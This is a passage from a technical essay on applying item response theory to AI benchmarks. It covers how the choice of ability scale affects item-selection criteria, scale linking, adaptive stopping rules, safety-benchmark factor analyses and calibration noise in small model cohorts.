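All of these rules allow for uncertainty about the system and take the items' parameters as known. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, does the reverse. The study uses answers from 12 language models to 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The response model, a neural-network method called PSN-IRT, gives each item a discrimination a, a difficulty b, a guessing rate c and a ceiling d, the pass rate of an extremely able system. Mandujano Reyes adds an approximate posterior distribution for the parameters and calculates

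Ī(θ) = average over b of I(θ | a, b, c, d).

This average varies only the difficulty, keeping the ability θ at a fixed reference value and a, c and d at their point estimates. Van der Linden's posterior-weighted information instead varies θ and keeps the item's parameters fixed. The study also estimates uncertainty about the models' abilities, but uses it to compare models.

The study counts an item's information as near zero if it is below 0.0001. The table gives the share of such items at five reference abilities, from the weakest model to the strongest.

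| Reference ability | Difficulty at its point estimate | Averaged over difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| −7.43 | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| −1.64 | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| 1.55 | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 3.47 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 6.78 | 88.0% | 6.5% |

Averaging an item's information over uncertainty in its difficulty can greatly change the result. An item with a = 2 and b = 0 has information of about 0.00002 for a system at θ = 6. If there is a 1% chance that its difficulty is really 6, the average rises to 0.01, about 400 times as much. Nearly all of this average comes from the chance that the difficulty estimate is badly wrong, so averaging favours the items with the least certain difficulties when a system is far from their estimated difficulty.

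The two versions also rank items differently. Their rank correlation was +0.28 at the reference ability of −1.64 and −0.40 at 3.47, where items ranked higher on point estimates tended to rank lower after averaging. A change of ability scale cannot explain this, because it leaves both rankings unchanged at a fixed reference ability. The shares in the table depend on the scale because the cut-off is a fixed number. On the e^θ scale, all information at θ = 3.47 would be about 1,000 times smaller, so more items would fall below the 0.0001 cut-off.

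Mandujano Reyes then used each version to select between 50 and 1,000 items and compared the models' ranking on those items with their ranking on the full set, scoring the models both by accuracy and by re-estimated ability. Averaging did better than point estimates in eight of the ten comparisons, all those with 100 items or more. With 200 items and re-estimated abilities, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.64 for point estimates, 0.87 for averaging and 0.96 for random items. Over all sizes and both ways of scoring, random selection did better than the two versions in 19 of 20 comparisons and was worse by 0.001 in the other.

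Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the target, a ranking from the same fitted model, which almost any reasonable set of items can recover easily. That explains why random items did well, but not why items chosen for their information did worse. One likely reason is that selecting the top items at a reference ability neglects models far from it, as a single-point rule would. The target ranking is also uncertain, because only two of the 66 pairs of models differed in ability at a posterior probability of 95%.

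The average leaves out uncertainty about discrimination, so an item whose discrimination is overestimated keeps its undeserved advantage under both versions. Mandujano Reyes tried varying a and b together, but the predicted pass probabilities then differed from the observed pass rates by 0.18 to 0.26 on average, compared with about 0.08 when only b varied.

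## How testing programmes fix the scale, and what carries over to AI

Because the scale is arbitrary, testing organisations usually fix it before they choose any items and then keep it for years. Everyone who uses that scale then gets the same items, even if the selection criterion depends on the scale. AI evaluators can copy some of these practices, but a cohort of AI models is a less stable basis for a scale than a population of students.

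### A reference population and a link back to it

Testing programmes first pick a reference population and set the mean and standard deviation of its scores to round numbers. The College Board did this for the verbal section of the SAT in 1941, giving that year's test-takers a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Later cohorts were scored on the same scale, so their mean could differ from 500, and by the early 1990s it was well below that.

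Each new batch of items then needs a link to the old scale. Mulder and van der Linden note that testing organisations use such links to carry the scale from one generation of items to the next. For one ability, the link has the form

θ_old = A·θ_new + B.

Suppose three anchor items appear in both tests, with difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 2 on the old scale. Analysts fit the new answers separately, standardising ability on the new cohort, and get difficulties of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for the same items. The old difficulties are 1.5 times as spread out, so A = 1.5. Matching the means then gives B = 0.5 − 1.5 × (−0.5) = 1.25. On the old scale, the new cohort therefore has a mean ability of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

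A new item with a = 1.8 and b = 1 converts to a = 1.8/1.5 = 1.2 and b = 1.5 × 1 + 1.25 = 2.75 on the old scale. The conversion leaves every pass probability unchanged but lowers the item's peak information from 0.81 to 0.36. An old item of the same difficulty with a = 1.5 has peak information of 0.56, so the old item is better. An evaluator who merged the two batches without linking them would compare discriminations of 1.8 and 1.5 and prefer the new item.

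Real anchors never agree this exactly, because every difficulty is an estimate. Testing organisations therefore use many anchors, and some methods match the items' whole curves instead of their difficulties. With several abilities, A becomes a matrix that can also rotate the axes and change the angles between them, and the anchors have to cover every ability.

### Choosing the axes before the items

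Mulder and van der Linden acknowledge that the abilities in a fitted model need not correspond to anything psychologists would recognise, because the axes can be rotated. They leave the choice of orientation to the people who calibrate the item pool and assume those people have already chosen a meaningful one.

Their slight preference for A-optimality over D-optimality assumes that the axes and units already express what the testing organisation wants to report, which makes adding up the variances a reasonable goal. If the axes are just whatever the fitting software produced, the sum has no particular meaning, and there is no longer a reason to prefer A-optimality. D-optimality would choose the same items in both cases.

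The assumption also affects how they describe the chosen items. They find that both criteria tend to select items that draw on a single ability, A-optimality more strongly, and they suggest using such findings to design item pools. But whether an item draws on a single ability depends on the axes. An item with discriminations (0.8, 0) for coding and reading has discriminations (0.8, −0.8) if the evaluator describes systems by their total ability and their reading ability. D-optimality may select this item on both sets of axes, but the item draws on a single ability only on the first. Advice to fill a pool with single-ability items is therefore useful only to evaluators who have settled on their axes.

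### Target curves and quotas

For a fixed test, a testing organisation often decides in advance how much information it needs at each ability level. A licensing exam needs high precision near the pass mark and little elsewhere, whereas a school survey needs moderate precision over a wide range. These requirements form a target information curve, which explicitly sets how much weight each ability level gets. Under a rule such as maximising total information, those weights depend on the choice of scale.

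A target converts between scales in the same way as information. If the target at some ability is T on θ, it is T·(dθ/dφ)² on φ, so a suite that meets the target on one scale also meets it on the other. When no feasible suite meets the target everywhere, the evaluator has to measure how far each one falls short, and some measures of the shortfall depend on the scale.

Suppose the target is 10 at both θ = 0 and θ = 2. Suite X provides 6 and 10, and suite Y provides 10 and 5. X has the smaller total shortfall on θ (4 against 5), but Y has the smaller total on e^θ (0.09 against 4), because changing to e^θ divides the shortfall at θ = 2 by about 55. Comparing the suites by their lowest ratio of information to target avoids this, since that ratio is 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y on every scale.

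Testing organisations also add content constraints, such as at least ten items on each topic or no more than two about the same passage. These constraints depend on how the items are labelled, not on ability, so reparameterising ability does not change them. They also limit the damage from a poor criterion. A quota for reading items would have prevented the trace-of-information criterion from leaving reading out of the suite. However, a quota does not guarantee precision, because the items that fill it may all be far too easy or too hard.

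### Selecting by one criterion and stopping by another

Even when the scale is fixed, the rule for selecting items can conflict with the rule for ending the test. Braeken and Paap (2020), in *Making Fixed-Precision Between-Item Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Tests Even Shorter*, studied adaptive tests of several abilities that stop when each ability has a standard error of at most 0.387. Such tests usually select items by D- or A-optimality, which reward combined precision across all the abilities. They can therefore select an item that mainly improves the estimate of an ability already measured precisely enough, and does little for the ability that still misses the threshold.

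The study compared the usual rules with two alternatives that take account of the stopping rule. One treats every ability that has reached the threshold as a nuisance ability. The other allows only items that measure at least one ability that has not yet reached it. Each item in these tests measured a single ability, so the two alternatives selected items in the same way.

The first simulation used an ideal pool of 260 pass/fail items, 65 for each of four abilities, and 10,000 simulated test-takers. The usual rules needed about 38% of the pool on average, and the alternatives saved 6 to 8 items. Four separate one-ability tests needed 55%, because they could not use an answer about one ability as evidence about another. (The four abilities had correlations of 0.7 in the prior.)

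The second simulation used a real pool of 194 items about quality of life, covering fatigue, disease-specific complaints, physical function, and social roles and activities. Each item had four or five graded responses and was highly informative, so tests were very short. D-optimality needed 12 items on average, separate tests 10, A-optimality 9 and the best alternatives 7. For 64% of the test-takers, D-optimality produced a longer test than separate testing did. Its invariance to units did not help, because the goal was to reach a stated precision on each ability, which is not what D-optimality optimises.

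On the real pool, the shorter tests matched the full pool's estimates less closely. The difference between a test's estimate and the full pool's had a standard deviation of 0.51 under most of the multi-ability rules, compared with 0.29 for separate tests. With so few answers, the prior pulled the estimates for unusual test-takers towards a typical profile.

The threshold depends on the units. When ability has a standard deviation of 1 in the population, a standard error of 0.387 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.85, since 1 − 0.387² = 0.85. Doubling the numbers for fatigue but keeping the threshold at 0.387 would mean the test needed four times as much information about fatigue. Braeken and Paap point out that each ability can have its own threshold. Dividing each standard error by its threshold gives a number without units, and a rule that always reduces the largest of these numbers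 makes the same choices whatever the units.

### Attempts at a privileged scale

Several psychometricians have looked for a scale justified by more than convention. In a 1975 *Psychometrika* paper, for example, Lord transformed the scale to remove the correlation between items' difficulty and discrimination.

For example, if discrimination rises with difficulty as a = e^(0.3b), an item with b = 0 has a = 1 and an item with b = 2 has a = 1.82. On θ, these items have information of 0.25 and 0.83 at their own difficulties. On a scale φ that increases faster at higher abilities, with dφ/dθ = e^(0.3θ), every item has information of 0.25 at its own difficulty. A rule that adds up information on φ over many models would no longer favour hard items merely because their curves are steeper on θ.

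This scale assumes that hard and easy items should discriminate equally well, which is plausible if item writers took the same care over both. But if many of the easy items have wrong answer keys, the easy items really are worse, and the new scale would hide that. The scale also depends on the pool, since another set of items could show a different relation between difficulty and discrimination. Finally, the item curves are logistic on θ but not on φ, so evening out discrimination across difficulties means giving up the logistic form.

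Another attempt to fix the scale makes the information of a whole test constant. If a reference suite has information I_ref(θ), the evaluator defines a new scale φ by dφ/dθ = √I_ref(θ), and the suite then has information of 1 at every ability. Results are easier to report on this scale because the same standard error applies to weak and strong systems, and a three-point gap is equally easy to detect anywhere.

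On such a scale, the total information of a new suite becomes

Σ I(θ_m)/I_ref(θ_m),

which is the sum of its relative efficiencies with respect to the reference suite. If the reference suite has information of 4 at θ = 0 and 25 at θ = 2, an extra unit of information counts as 0.25 for a model at θ = 0 and 0.04 for one at θ = 2. The rule therefore favours items that help where the reference suite was weak. That may be sensible, but it assumes that the precision of the reference suite is the right standard of comparison. Anyone who starts from a different reference suite gets a different scale. Using the new suite as its own reference would be circular, since every suite has constant information on the scale built from it.

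### Cohorts of AI models

A testing organisation can calibrate its items on thousands of students who resemble next year's students, but AI evaluators have far fewer test-takers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a repository of models' answers to individual items, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. It also lists small samples of models and changes in AI systems over time among the obstacles to using psychometric methods.

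The entries are also related. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold. For those models, the data can hardly show whether the model is strong or has a good scaffold, so an evaluator who wanted separate axes for the two would rely mostly on the assumptions of the statistical model. Among the runs where models and scaffolds did cross, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 14%.

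Evaluators usually standardise ability, which makes matters worse because the unit then depends on which models they happened to include. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, estimate ability under a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

This does no harm with one ability, but with several, a change of unit alters how much weight A-optimality gives each one. Suppose 30 models have a standard deviation of 1 in both coding and reading, and an evaluator adds 30 newer models that are 4 units better at coding but no better at reading. The variance of coding rises from 1 to 5. After the scales are standardised again, A-optimality gives errors in coding a fifth of their former weight, enough to switch the choice from the coding item to the mixed item in the earlier example. Faster improvement in coding therefore lowers the weight given to measuring it, even if nobody has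 decided that coding matters less.

Standardising also does not make the abilities normally distributed. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) notes that several peaks or heavy tails remain after the change of scale. In the example, the coding abilities form two clusters, and the mean lies 2 units on the old scale from the centre of each. An item with a = 2 on that scale and its difficulty at the mean would have information of 1.00 for a model at the mean, but hardly any models are there. For a model at the centre of either cluster, the item's information would be 0.07.

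AI evaluators have one advantage over schools, because a model with published weights can take new items at any time with its abilities unchanged. A set of such models could serve as anchors, linking new items to the existing scale even after the old items have leaked into training data and can no longer be used for linking. The evaluator would also have to keep the scaffold and settings fixed. Bulut's data include 39 runs in one scaffold, mini-swe-agent, which would be a natural choice for coding tasks.

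Models behind a company's interface are riskier anchors. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared one such model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, with its answers from two months earlier. The scores differed on 33.6% of items, whereas resampling alone would have changed about 2%. The company had apparently changed something without changing the model's name.

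### Three safety factors and three short tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 192 AI models and eight safety benchmarks, in what they describe as the largest psychometric study of such benchmarks so far. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, then looked for common factors in the eight resulting abilities, using the 134 AI models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

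Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used an oblique rotation, which allows the factors to be correlated, and named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm and 0.01 with truthfulness. The rotation turns the axes so that each benchmark relates strongly to as few factors as possible, which makes the factors easier to name but does not improve the fit. Another set of benchmarks could lead to other axes. The number of factors is also uncertain. One standard criterion indicated two instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that there are at least two.

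They built a separate fixed test of 25 items for each of the three factors. The table compares these tests with random sets of the same size, using models that were not used to select the items. Errors are root mean squared errors.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
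| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A separate test for each factor avoids trading precision on one factor against precision on another. Each test measures only one factor, so the factor's unit cannot affect which items are chosen, and the evaluator decides how much effort to give each factor by setting its number of items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread the same number of items over a single test of all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Much of that fall probably comes from having fewer truthfulness items, which is the trade-off that separate tests prevent.

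Separate tests waste information because they ignore correlations between factors. For example, answers about refusal strictness are also evidence about contextual harm, which a joint method could use. Braeken and Paap's results with an ideal item pool suggest that the waste can be large, although the abilities in their study were somewhat more strongly correlated than these factors.

The direction of an axis can matter as much as the choice of items. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models do badly on it, whereas HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give higher scores for refusals. Averaging all eight benchmarks therefore partly cancels out refusal strictness. With 25 random items, the rank correlation with the full average was 0.65, and reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard raised it to 0.82, a bigger improvement over random items than any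 item-selection method achieved. But reversing the sign also changes what the average means, because refusing harmless requests now raises the score. The reversed version suits an evaluator who wants to measure strictness, but not one who wants a score for good behaviour.

### How noisy the calibration is

This assumes that the item parameters are roughly right. To check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves, fitted each benchmark separately on each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, the discrimination of these items was only 28% of its first-half value on AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

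The loss in information is larger, because information grows with the square of discrimination. An item that keeps 28% of its discrimination keeps about 8% of its peak information, and one that keeps 68% keeps about 46%. Part of the change could arise because each half sets its own unit, but random halves of one cohort are unlikely to differ in spread by close to a factor of three. The main cause is selection. When an item happens to separate a small group of models perfectly, its fitted curve becomes almost vertical, and such items fill the top of the list.

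In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods over 18,000 conditions. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated answers under three response models. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Those that could handle them gave unreliable results about items and rankings when the set of models was small or its abilities were not normally distributed. One of the four was variational inference, which Spagliardi and colleagues used with their small cohorts.

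Bulut followed a recommendation from Jiang and colleagues to simulate answers from the fitted model and check whether refitting recovers the parameters. In simulated leaderboards with roughly 27 to 54 runs, estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But Bulut's model gives every task the same discrimination, so its parameters are easier to recover than those of a 2PL model. The 2PL model fitted the real data better, though the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. An evaluator with data on few AI models could reasonably give every item the same discrimination and choose items by difficulty alone. This loses some efficiency but avoids selecting items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

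Models with several abilities are harder to fit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports fits with two and three abilities on 14 small benchmarks. A standard diagnostic should be close to 1 when repeated runs of the fitting algorithm agree. With two abilities, it was 1.48 or higher on 13 of the benchmarks. The runs may have settled on different axes, which would raise the diagnostic even if their predictions agreed. Either way, an evaluator who took the axes from a single run and applied A-optimality would be choosing items on an arbitrary scale.

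### A check that an evaluator can run

An evaluator who has a fitted response model and a criterion can measure how much the scale matters for a particular pool:

1. List the scales that someone could reasonably defend. With one ability, these might be the logistic scale, expected accuracy on the whole pool, and a scale with constant information for a reference suite. With several, they might include units based on the cohort, on the items or on the gap between two named models, and any alternative axes that have a clear meaning.
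2. Convert the fitted model to each scale without refitting it, including any prior and any target curve.
3. Select a suite on each scale with the same criterion, budget and quotas.
4. Count the items that each pair of suites shares.
5. Score every suite by the criterion on every scale, and divide the best result by the suite's result (or the reverse, if higher is better). This ratio is the suite's efficiency on that scale.

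Refitting in step 2 could change the response model as well as the scale. Even a change of unit can alter the fit, because priors are set in a particular unit. For example, Spagliardi and colleagues use a prior for discrimination with a median of 1. If the unit of ability doubled in size, every discrimination should double, but the same prior would pull the estimates back towards 1.

Efficiency matters more than the number of shared items. Suppose an evaluator uses A-optimality to choose 100 items from a large pool of equally informative coding and reading items, each measuring only one ability. The next table shows the effect of multiplying the reading numbers by a constant.

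| Reading numbers multiplied by | Coding items | Reading items | Items shared with the original suite | Efficiency on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 45 | 55 | 95 | 99% |
| 1.5 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 96% |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 83 | 88% |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75% |

Small changes of unit make the chosen suite barely worse, because near the optimum, moving a few items from one ability to the other slightly increases one variance and slightly decreases the other. Doubling the unit makes the suite 12% worse, although the two suites still share 83 items.

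Conversely, two scales can lead to suites that have no items in common but perform almost equally well. Suppose a pool contains 50 questions in two versions each, all with a = 1. The easier versions have difficulty 0.98 and the harder ones 1.02. The evaluator wants the 50 items with the highest total information about two models, at θ = 0 and θ = 2. On the scale e^θ, the weaker model has nearly all the weight, so the evaluator selects the 50 easier versions. On −e^(−θ), the stronger model does, so the evaluator selects the 50 harder ones. Each suite is about 98% efficient on the other's scale, because the two versions of a question are almost interchangeable. Large pools contain many such near-duplicates, and a tiny change in the weights can swap one for another.

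To judge an efficiency of 88%, the evaluator can compare it with the effect of changing the cohort. This involves drawing a new cohort at random from the existing models, refitting the item parameters, linking them to the original scale and selecting again. The evaluator should draw whole model families rather than single models, because scores within a family are correlated. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) do this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* when they estimate the uncertainty of correlations between benchmarks. Their 53 models come from only 31 families, so drawing models one by one would make the results look more stable than they are.

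Scoring the suites with the parameters used to select the original suite also biases the comparison in that suite's favour, because it contains the items whose discrimination those parameters overestimate. The evaluator can avoid this by selecting items with parameters fitted to half of the families and calculating efficiency with parameters fitted to the other half, after linking the two sets of parameters. The second set is noisy too, so averaging over many splits helps.

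If changing the scale causes a 1% loss and redrawing the cohort causes a 15% loss, the evaluator should spend the next week collecting answers from more models. The top items lost so much discrimination in the split-half test that this may well be the usual situation with current cohorts. If changing the scale causes the larger loss, more models will not help, because the two suites serve different goals and the evaluator has to decide which errors matter. Either way, the evaluator will need to repeat the check for future models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn in a summary post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, that their item parameters are specific to their cohort and that later models will require their own calibration.
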